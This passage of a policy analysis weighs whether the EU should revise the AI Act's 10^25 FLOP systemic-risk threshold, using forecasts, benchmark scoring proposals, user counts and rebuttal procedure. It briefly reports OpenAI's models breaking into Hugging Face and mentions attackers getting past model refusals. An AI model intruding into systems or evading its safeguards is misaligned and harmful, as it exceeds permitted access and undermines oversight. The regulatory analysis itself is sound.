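It is also unclear whether the models covered by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have been the most advanced. The chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. Epoch AI has no compute figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4. On public data, nobody could have said with confidence that the threshold would cover any of the three.

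If the Commission published a draft in February 2027, a new threshold could take effect at the end of August. Kumar and Manning's medians imply that about 40 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by then, at least twice as many as the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want. Only about ten would exceed 10^27 even at the end of that year. To leave 10 to 20 models above the threshold, the Commission would have to choose a number between the two, and that number would go out of date just as quickly.

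### Two ways to keep the number current

Erben and colleagues expect any fixed number to age, and they suggest two complementary remedies.

One option is a dynamic threshold, which the Commission would set relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, this rule would currently give 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the recommended 10^26 FLOP. If a developer has since completed a run five times larger, in line with a year of growth at the recent rate, the rule would give 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

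A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would keep the workload steady. The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year above that level, with little change from 2025 to 2028 (last column of the table). The number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. A developer planning a long training run couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when the run ended. A leading company could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. For example, announcing a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold for everyone to 10^27. Basing the threshold on the trend across several frontier models would limit that influence. Neither version would account for better algorithms.

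Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds, but it is uncertain whether that includes replacing a number with a formula that generates new ones. Parliament and the Council could object when the Commission adopted the formula, but not each time the formula changed the threshold.

The other remedy is a twice-yearly review by the enforcement authority, with advice from technical experts. Each review would cover how many models the threshold captures, how much more capable recent models have become, and how much algorithmic efficiency has improved.

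The AI Office should find the first of these easiest, since providers must notify it when their models cross the threshold. Measuring capability gains means comparing recent models on common tests, ideally including some just above the threshold to see whether those keep up with the most capable models. Evidence on efficiency is the most expensive. Erben and colleagues say that experiments at the scale of frontier models cost too much for most researchers to run. They ask whether the authorities could pay for targeted ablation studies, in which researchers train a model with and without a particular technique to see how much it contributes.

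The experts do not say how to weigh the results against each other. A growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, while better efficiency can be a reason to lower it, and a single review is likely to find both.

They recommend the twice-yearly reviews in their summary, but in the detailed discussion they lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body, which would build up expertise and could react to sudden breakthroughs. The AI Office could do both by monitoring developments continuously and calling an early review when something important changes.

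The procedure for delegated acts is too slow to update the threshold every six months. It takes about seven to ten months from the publication of a draft, so the next review would begin before the previous change had taken effect. Erben and colleagues calculate that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for a doubling of training compute. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, compute would grow by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.8 during the procedure alone. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, which developers could use for planning while the formal amendment was pending.

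### Burdens on companies and on the AI Office

Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on their companies. He also listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the experts who wanted a revised threshold and a way to rebut the presumption.

France would gain from a higher threshold because the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral AI, with Mistral Large at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. Both would be far below a threshold of 10^26. At present the presumption gives Mistral the same duties for these models as Google has for models that took many times more compute. No German company is on the list, but other EU developers could join it. According to Epoch AI, developers in the EU had trained 45 models above 10^23 FLOP by September 2025, and training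 a model with 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year.

Relief for companies is not among the technological grounds in Article 51(3), however, so it can't justify an amendment.

The argument from the AI Office's workload has a similar weakness. Erben and colleagues treat the regulator's capacity as a hard limit on how many models the presumption should cover, because each assessment takes time and scarce expertise. The concern is fair, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But Erben and colleagues had no estimate of how many models the regulator could assess thoroughly, and they list this as an open question.

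The Act also makes providers responsible for evaluating their own models. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers, and keeps formal requests for information or model access for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The AI Office could therefore oversee 70 systemic-risk models and examine ten of them closely. It would still have to read notifications and incident reports for all 70, so each additional model would add to its workload, but by less than if the AI Office had to test every model.

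A shortage of staff is also not one of the grounds in Article 51(3), and it has other remedies. Kumar and Manning mention a larger regulator and lighter duties for less risky models as alternatives to covering fewer models. The chairs asked for action on the threshold and many more staff in the same statement.

### Whether the extra models are harmless

Counts and forecasts of how many models have the extra duties don't show that models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could safely do without them. The JRC experts judge that earlier generations of models probably pose no systemic risk, but they report no tests of those models to support this.

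One argument for raising the threshold is that a model that was once dangerous may become less so as society adapts and other AI models help defend against the harm. This is plausible for some risks, such as cyberattacks, where defenders can use newer models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It seems less plausible for a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon, unless other safeguards have improved.

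Erben and colleagues also argue that the regulator should raise the threshold if evaluations of the models above it consistently found minimal risk. The Commission would need results from across the range, because the 23 models that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would free from the presumption are a mixed group, including both GPT-4, from 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025 alongside Claude Opus 4. A finding that GPT-4 poses little risk today would be weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 does too.

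The AI Office has been receiving information from providers since August 2025, so it can begin this comparison. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so the Office may have the least information about the models that matter most to the argument.

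## The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 or lowering it

The Commission has a reason to keep the extra duties on models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as long as it has no published evidence that they are harmless. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) urged the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP by delegated act, because he thought models of that size, such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, already demonstrated systemic risks.

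Support for exactly 10^25 is harder to find, even among people who want strict enforcement. In November 2026, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and two members of the European Parliament (Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper) asked EU leaders in an open letter for full enforcement of the rules on frontier models and for the capacity to verify what providers declare about their compute, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk's summary mentions no preferred threshold. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both demands are compatible with a higher threshold, since the AI Office could enforce the rules strictly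 against fewer companies.

Other writers defend compute thresholds in general. The think tank CFG praised the 10^25 presumption as a pragmatic way to classify models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours such thresholds because compute is objective and lets regulators intervene early. It also predicts that any fixed number will become outdated and recommends that regulators be able to revise it quickly, so its argument supports 10^25 only provisionally.

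### The unequal costs of error

When the threshold covers a harmless model, the provider pays for evaluations and paperwork that achieve little. But the provider of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may release it without assessing systemic risks at all, and the public bears most of the damage.

Hacker put the cost of covering a model quite low, citing a study by The Future Society which estimated that compliance would add roughly 1% to the development costs of a 10^24 FLOP model. If such a model cost €100 million to develop, compliance would cost €1 million. If the duties could prevent an accident costing €1 billion, covering these models would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident for every thousand models.

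These figures are illustrative except for the 1%, which is an estimate from 2023, before the Code of Practice spelled out what providers should do. It also leaves out the AI Office's time. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many accidents the duties prevent, and that number affects the result more than the compliance cost does.

Timing is another reason that missing a model is a worse error than wrongly including one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider has the extra duties from the moment its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designates a model that the threshold missed, the duties start only when it informs the provider, which could be months after release. If anyone can download the model, designating it by then would not recall the copies already downloaded.

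This argument's weakness is that it has no obvious stopping point. It supports 10^25 over 10^26, but it also supports 10^24 over 10^25, and Hacker wanted mandatory adversarial testing for all foundation models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10^25 "at the frontier" and 10^24 below it. It calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious option but says it may create unnecessary burdens. The largest known training run now uses about 50 times the threshold, so 10^25 is now below the frontier and the EU's position has become more cautious without a change in the number.

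Caution, like costs and benefits, is not one of the technological grounds in Article 51(3). The Commission could use it only to choose among numbers that already meet that article's test, or to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate before raising the threshold.

### How a provider can rebut the presumption

A broad threshold is easier to defend if providers of harmless models can escape it. Article 52(2) gives them that chance, and the Commission's guidelines explain how it works.

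The provider submits its notification to the Commission, possibly before training has finished. It must report its estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it made the estimate. It can also argue in the notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Article 52(2) mentions only systemic risk, but the Commission accepts this kind of argument because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

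The provider should support its argument with benchmark results. If the model is unfinished, the provider can forecast them, for example with a scaling analysis that extrapolates from how performance has grown with compute. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that could affect capability, such as the model's architecture, how they selected the training data, and the tools they expect it to use.

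A provider can also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission rules out the most obvious argument, that safeguards make the model safe. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of the provider's work under Article 55. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives providers a firmer legal basis for arguing that there is no systemic risk, because it reads Article 51 as requiring such risk in addition to high-impact capabilities. If that reading is right, evidence for a new threshold should also cover risk.

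The provider must produce evidence, with arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore in a better position than one whose model used 9 × 10^25, and it should have a decent case if its model's benchmark scores are also far below those of the leading models.

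The law firm DLA Piper is less optimistic, noting that a provider may struggle to prove that its model has not developed unexpected abilities and never will. It also thinks the Commission has kept broad discretion over which models count as the most advanced.

Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The duties continue to apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

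Rebuttal does little to account for models ageing. A model that is among the most advanced when its provider notifies the Commission in 2026 may be mediocre by 2029, but neither Article 52(2) nor the guidelines clearly give the provider a later chance to rebut the presumption. The right to request reassessment after six months applies to designated models. Rebuttal can therefore remove a model that was never at the frontier, but perhaps not one that has fallen behind it. Those who want a higher threshold object mostly to the treatment of older models, so rebuttal addresses only part of their objection.

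### Rebuttals as evidence, and the time they take

Rebuttals could help the Commission decide where to set the threshold, because each one pairs a compute estimate with capability results, often for a model near the threshold, and much of that information is otherwise confidential. If the Commission accepted nearly every rebuttal for models below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, it would have good evidence that 10^25 was too low. A shortage of rebuttals would be harder to interpret, because providers might agree that their models qualify or might see little point in contesting duties that continue to apply during the procedure.

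Providers also choose whether to file, so the Commission would see a skewed sample of scores. A company with a weak model has a reason to submit them, while one with a surprisingly strong model just above the threshold does not.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ruled on any rebuttal or designated any model. Under the guidelines, the Commission will give the provider reasons for a decision, but it does not commit to publishing them. The Act requires a public list of systemic-risk models, but the list would not show why a model was on it or whether its provider had tried to rebut the presumption. To use these decisions in support of a new threshold, the Commission would have to publish at least a summary of them.

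The main practical objection is that a threshold covering many older models takes up the AI Office's scarce staff time. Rebuttals could add to this work, because each requires an assessment, a hearing and a reasoned decision. If the providers of 25 older models all contested their classification, the Commission would have to run 25 procedures, whereas raising the threshold could remove the presumption for all of them at once.

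A higher threshold would create different work, however, because the Commission would have to find the dangerous models below it and build a case for designating each one. It would have to gather the evidence for those cases itself, whereas a provider rebutting the presumption supplies the evidence about its own model, to which it has the best access. The lower threshold therefore uses staff time better if rebuttals are few or straightforward, and the higher one does if few models below it would need designation. The Commission could estimate the number of rebuttals and designations, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate.

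### What DeepSeek-V3 proves

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process any one token. For models built like this, the rule of thumb counts only the active parameters, as the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* specifies. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

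6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the presumption applied. Fine-tuning and the other work that counts toward the legal total would have to take twice as much compute as the main training run to bring the model up to 10^25.

DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o on standard benchmarks. It beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of them, although Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier concluded in 2025 that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. He said in the same statement that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, so the Commission saw that the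 threshold could both miss capable models and cover too many others.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model can come close to the leading models of its time without triggering the presumption. It is less certain that it matched the most advanced models, as the legal definition requires. The full version of OpenAI's o1, released the same month as DeepSeek-V3, was well ahead of it on difficult mathematics.

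The example also does not prove that the Commission should lower the threshold. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a weaker model that took about twice as much compute. The Commission could instead have covered DeepSeek-V3 alone by designating it. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation whether or not its compute exceeded the threshold. But the rules on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek-V3's release, so the case provides little evidence of how quickly designation works.

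DeepSeek-V3 is evidence against raising the threshold. It used a third of 10^25 FLOP, so it already falls below the current threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would leave a much wider range of efficient models below it, and the Commission would depend on designation to cover them. How serious this is depends on how common such models become. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers improve smaller specialised models and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

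Other examples are weaker. The German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe told the AI Office in 2025 that capable models can fall below a compute threshold, citing a claim that OpenAI's o4-mini has around 8 billion parameters. But its comment was about the much lower threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, and the parameter count is unconfirmed. If the count were correct and OpenAI had used as many tokens as Meta did for Llama 3.1, the main training run would have taken about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

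Some models would fall below any plausible new threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission can designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, partly because of the specific type of its inputs and outputs. Even a threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would not cover ESM3, so lowering the threshold is a poor substitute for designation when models are this specialised.

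### Predictability for companies

A developer can work out before training whether its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, then budget for evaluations and decide when to notify the Commission. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a definite cut-off where the Act's other terms are vague. The law firm Cravath (2026) prefers clear criteria and thinks a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

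Some in industry disagree that compute provides this clarity. BSA (2025), a software trade group, complained that the "rigid" compute threshold in the draft guidelines created legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers. It also objected that the AI Office expected to update the approach.

Such an update can unsettle companies, as the guidelines show. In April 2025 the AI Office proposed 10^22 FLOP as the sign that a model is general-purpose. By July the Commission had raised this to 10^23, because some of the small models it had used as reference examples were non-commercial research projects. A company with a text model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would have gone from presumably covered to presumably not covered in three months.

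Predictability is a much stronger argument against lowering the 10^25 threshold than against raising it. If the Commission lowered it to 10^24, a company that had been selling a 4 × 10^24 FLOP model for a year would have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks. Raising it would waste some of the money companies had spent on compliance but would impose no new duties.

Companies have also known from the start that the threshold was provisional. The Commission could therefore cite predictability as a reason to announce a change well in advance or to delay when it applies. It would be harder for the Commission to cite predictability as a reason to keep a threshold it accepted was outdated.

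### Waiting for the first enforcement data

The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to learn how the duties work in practice. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. The answers could show what these providers have found in their evaluations and what the work costs them.

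If the Commission raised the threshold first, it would lose much of this information. Providers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to evaluate systemic risks or report serious incidents, so the Commission would find it harder to tell if raising the threshold had been a mistake. Keeping 10^25 for another year would mean another year of compliance costs and staff time, but the Commission would continue to receive the reports.

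More enforcement data won't necessarily help the Commission decide on the threshold, though. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Their newest models are probably among those trained with the most compute on the market, so the Commission may learn little from their answers about a three-year-old model just above 10^25 FLOP. To inform the decision, the AI Office would need to ask the providers of such models the same questions.

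If the Commission waits, it also needs an end date, because Article 51(3) obliges it to act once a change is necessary. August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends, would be a sensible date.

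## The case for adding capability tests and user numbers

Raising or lowering the threshold would still leave training compute as the only trigger for the presumption. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported that in January 2025 the French government asked the Commission to update the reference criteria and indicators for systemic-risk models as well as the threshold. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object to compute thresholds on principle, because such thresholds tie the law to one way of making models capable, while most of the Act applies to AI systems whatever technology they use. They doubt that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating risk, and they ask the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop models, were among the CERRE members that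 supported the project.

Article 51(3) already lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators". On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre announced six studies by outside experts, none of which represents the Commission's position. One is the compute study that recommends 10^26 FLOP. Three others propose measures the Commission could add, covering capability, dangerous behaviour and number of users.

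### Combining benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one score and compare it with that of a reference model. Their trial used four:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes
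- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, simple programming tasks

They would add two tests of agents, meaning models that carry out longer tasks with tools, but left these out of the trial.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, uses this pattern to find the weighted combination of results that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. Across 33 models, the best combination accounted for 69% of the variation, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The score of a new model is:

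score = sum over all benchmarks of w × (x − m) / s

Here x is the model's result on a benchmark, m is the average result of the models in the trial, s is a factor that puts all the benchmarks on the same scale, and w is the weight from the analysis. Because w, m and s stay fixed once the trial is done, the calculation reduces to multiplying each result, written as a fraction, by w/s, adding the products and subtracting 5.25.

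The regulator would choose a reference model on the border of being included, and its score would become the threshold. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Their results for Llama 3.1 405B give:

| Benchmark | Result | Weight (w/s) | Result × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.732 | 2.60 | 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.359 | 3.27 | 1.174 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.452 | 2.30 | 1.040 |
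| HumanEval | 0.829 | 1.98 | 1.641 |
| Total | | | 5.758 |

Subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.51, or 0.52 with unrounded weights, so Llama 3.1 405B falls below the line, even though Meta used nearly four times the threshold's compute to train it. DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of 10^25 FLOP to train, scores 1.83. The capability score therefore reverses the result of the compute test for both models.

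The number of models that qualify depends heavily on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only o1-preview and o3-mini would qualify if the regulator chose o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 that scores 2.79. Hobbhahn and colleagues provide a formula for ranking models but leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, so the Commission would still have to decide how close to the top a model must be to count as one of the most advanced.

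The proposed testing would run in steps to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next step has cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass it would take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. These percentages are illustrative. It is unclear whether a model drops out at the second step by missing one cut-off or only by missing both. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, so it would drop out if missing one cut-off is enough but continue if a model must miss both. A legal text would need more precise wording.

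Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept, and its data have obvious problems. DeepSeek-R1 ranks near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The results also list Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, which is hard to believe. The ranking changes little when they remove any one benchmark, but the individual results are still not reliable enough to classify a model.

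### Testing for dangerous behaviour

A model can be behind the frontier on general tests and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes safety benchmarks as a second trigger alongside capability. One such benchmark, AILuminate from the industry group MLCommons, uses prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 categories. Many models fail more than 10% of the time.

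Vanschoren offers no formula for combining such results. He proposes a procedure with two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes cheap capability tests and quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that falls below a minimum capability level and raises no red flags usually needs no more testing.
2. Models above that level, and those intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, take targeted tests on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

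A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum level and decide what counts as a red flag.

Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature, but testing for manipulation and loss of control as still in its early stages. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but warns that many such evaluations cover only a narrow issue and that many contain model-written material, which can be unreliable.

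Working instructions for an attack are good evidence that the model that gave them has a dangerous capability. But a model that passes a fixed test may still be dangerous, because the test can miss unforeseen harms and expert attackers may find a way round the model's refusals. Vanschoren therefore wants both benchmarks and red-teaming, in which human experts look for weaknesses.

These results would also be hard to use for classification. Many safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and refusal is a safeguard. Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards do not show that a model poses no systemic risk, so a provider could not escape the duties with a low failure rate alone. The Commission would need results from the model without its safeguards. A high failure rate is also ambiguous, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. If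 much weaker models fail just as often, the risk may not meet that definition.

### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. If the definition included indirect exposure, nearly every internet user would count towards every major model.

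They are mostly concerned about bias. A slight political slant has little effect in one conversation but could influence public debate across millions of them, even if the model is far from the frontier. They expect such harms to be less severe than those from the most capable models, but think the harms are almost certainly happening already.

Every organisation that gives people access to a model, above a certain size, would report three monthly figures for it:

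1. registered users who sent the model more than N requests through a website or app
2. unique internet addresses that did so without registration
3. users who made more than N requests through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model

The authority would add up the figures from all organisations. Suppose a developer reports 2 million registered users, 300,000 internet addresses and 5,000 API users in the EU. One of those API users is a company whose own app gives 1 million people access to the same model, and the company reports them separately. The total is 3,305,000. This includes the company itself as well as its million customers, and it double-counts anyone who uses both services. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect.

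The authority would have to choose N, which Röttger and colleagues think should be above one but not very high. It would also need a reporting threshold, probably in the thousands of users, and a much higher one, perhaps in the millions, above which reach counts towards systemic risk. Nobody has the data to set these yet, so the researchers suggest collecting reports for several months first. They reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using, and public figures such as downloads because these do not measure use.

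The plan does not address whether the Act permits such reporting. It would apply to developers and to cloud companies that host other developers' models, so the Commission would need a legal basis for requiring reports from both.

### The Annex XIII criteria

The Act already uses several of these measures when the Commission designates an individual model. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must take into account:

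- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, including state-of-the-art thresholds for each type
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, adaptability, scalability and access to tools
- the model's impact on the internal market due to its reach
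- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not assign weights to its criteria. The European Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that work as agents.

The only number in the list concerns reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market when its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Meeting this threshold satisfies one criterion but does not by itself make the model a systemic-risk model. The threshold counts businesses with access, whereas Röttger and colleagues count people who use the model.

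Annex XIII can cover models that a general capability score would misjudge. MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, for example, would show almost nothing about a protein model's abilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* relies on the annex's explicit mention of biological sequences and on peer-reviewed work describing ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design.

The Commission could use its separate power in Article 52(4) to turn the JRC proposals into more precise criteria. That may take time, since Bertuzzi reported in February 2026 that the Commission had made the designation criteria a lower priority.

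### What evidence each measure would need

To use the capability score in law, the Commission would need clean results for a wide range of current models. It would also have to show that the score predicts performance on other tasks, including dangerous ones, beyond the four benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues did not test whether the score is linked to systemic risk in this way. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes the Code of Practice's list of capabilities and propensities that providers must evaluate, and the Commission could use that list to look for gaps.

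To use safety benchmarks, the Commission needs evidence that failing them leads to harm outside the test. Researchers can gather some through human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. Users are fairly easy to count, but their number may not indicate the kind of risk the Act covers, so the Commission would need evidence that it does. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* gives the example of false statements by chatbots, which become less common as models improve. Even if these errors mislead millions of users, they are hard to describe as a risk specific to the most advanced models.

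A provider near the threshold would also have a reason to manipulate its results. Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.11 in the trial, so losing 3.5 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would bring it below GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, specify exactly how to run each test, and use the regulator's own result if it was substantially higher. They also expect providers to avoid low scores because customers might think the model was poor. That deterrent is weaker if a provider can publish a high score obtained with elaborate prompting and report a lower one under the official procedure. The Commission would need to repeat a sample of tests, preferably with hidden questions, to learn how often reported scores were wrong.

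Röttger and colleagues count each version of a model separately, so a provider could also stay below the user threshold by splitting its users among several nearly identical versions. The authority would need a rule for adding up the users of those versions.

Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In the trial, which reflects February 2025, the top HumanEval result was 97%. They thought it plausible that by May HumanEval no longer meaningfully distinguished between frontier models. By July they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. A fixed score based on the February trial would therefore have been out of date within five months, less time than the Commission needs to adopt a delegated act and bring it into force.

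They recommend updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the test instructions every six months. The Commission could try to put the method in a delegated act and publish these details separately. But the details would determine which models are covered, and Parliament and the Council would have no veto over the updates.

Some in industry use this turnover to argue for keeping compute as an option. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric but says that saturation and the lack of standard methods leave companies without legal certainty. It asks for a capability test as an optional alternative to compute thresholds, and for a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But if providers could choose their test, each would have a reason to pick the one that kept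 its model outside the presumption.

Training compute is available earlier than any of the three measures. A developer can run benchmarks on a partly trained model or forecast the results, but a forecast is harder to verify than a compute estimate. A model has no users until it is released. These measures are therefore better suited to checking and correcting the compute presumption than to replacing it.

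### How far the power to supplement extends

The clearest use of the power would be to specify benchmarks for Article 51(1)(a). That provision classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with tools that include "indicators and benchmarks", but it names none. A provider must notify the Commission when its model meets this condition, even if training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of an efficient model currently has no official score for checking whether it does. A delegated act could set one, and providers of models above 10^25 FLOP could use the same test to rebut the presumption.

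It is unclear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether, since neither "amend" nor "supplement" clearly covers deleting the presumption. Recital 111 says that the compute threshold should be "supplemented with benchmarks and indicators for model capability", which implies that the threshold remains. Basing the presumption on compute may also be an essential part of the law, and only the legislators can change essential parts.

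Recital 173 gives some support for a broader power. It describes a power to amend "the threshold, benchmarks and indicators", and supplementing is only one way to amend them. On that reading, the Commission could rewrite all the tests as long as high-impact capabilities remained the underlying condition. But a recital cannot extend the wording of an article, so this argument probably isn't strong enough to rely on. The Commission might instead raise the threshold so high that no model reached it, but that threshold would not reflect the state of the art.

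User numbers are harder to justify under Article 51(3) than capability tests. Recital 111 allows thresholds and tools to take account of how many users a model may affect, but Article 51(1)(a) concerns capabilities, which user numbers do not measure. Restoring the business-user presumption by delegated act would also reverse the legislators' decision to drop it from the draft article. It would be legally safer for the Commission to use Article 52(4) to refine how user numbers count towards designation.

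In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google urged negotiators to reject a separate tier for "general purpose systems at scale" and warned that the proposed thresholds might be poor proxies for risk.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that US law cover companies based on their spending on advanced AI research and development, rather than on the properties of their models. Its sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on this work in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer's duties could then extend to all its frontier AI activities.

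Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the danger comes from outside any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from theft, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A compute threshold could miss the small models, and none of the JRC's three measures would detect the poor security. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would have to update a company-based trigger less often.

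They also object to capability triggers, because a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. The JRC's capability score partly avoids this problem by using general benchmarks that companies already run to advertise their models. The objection applies more strongly to safety benchmarks, which test directly for abilities a company might prefer not to find.

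Spending is a poor guide in other cases. The sample rule would exempt a company that spent $900 million a year, even if it had one of the best models, but cover one that spent $2 billion on mediocre models. Companies could also dispute which research counts towards the total.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. It defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She would prefer a capability-based definition that the authorities update regularly.

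The EU would need new legislation to base the duties in Article 55 on company size or spending. Those duties apply to providers because of the models they offer, and Article 51 classifies models, not companies. The Commission can change thresholds, supplement indicators and update the designation criteria, but none of these powers lets it regulate a company regardless of its models. It also could not easily add a revenue condition like California's to the presumption, because exempting smaller companies is not a response to technological change.

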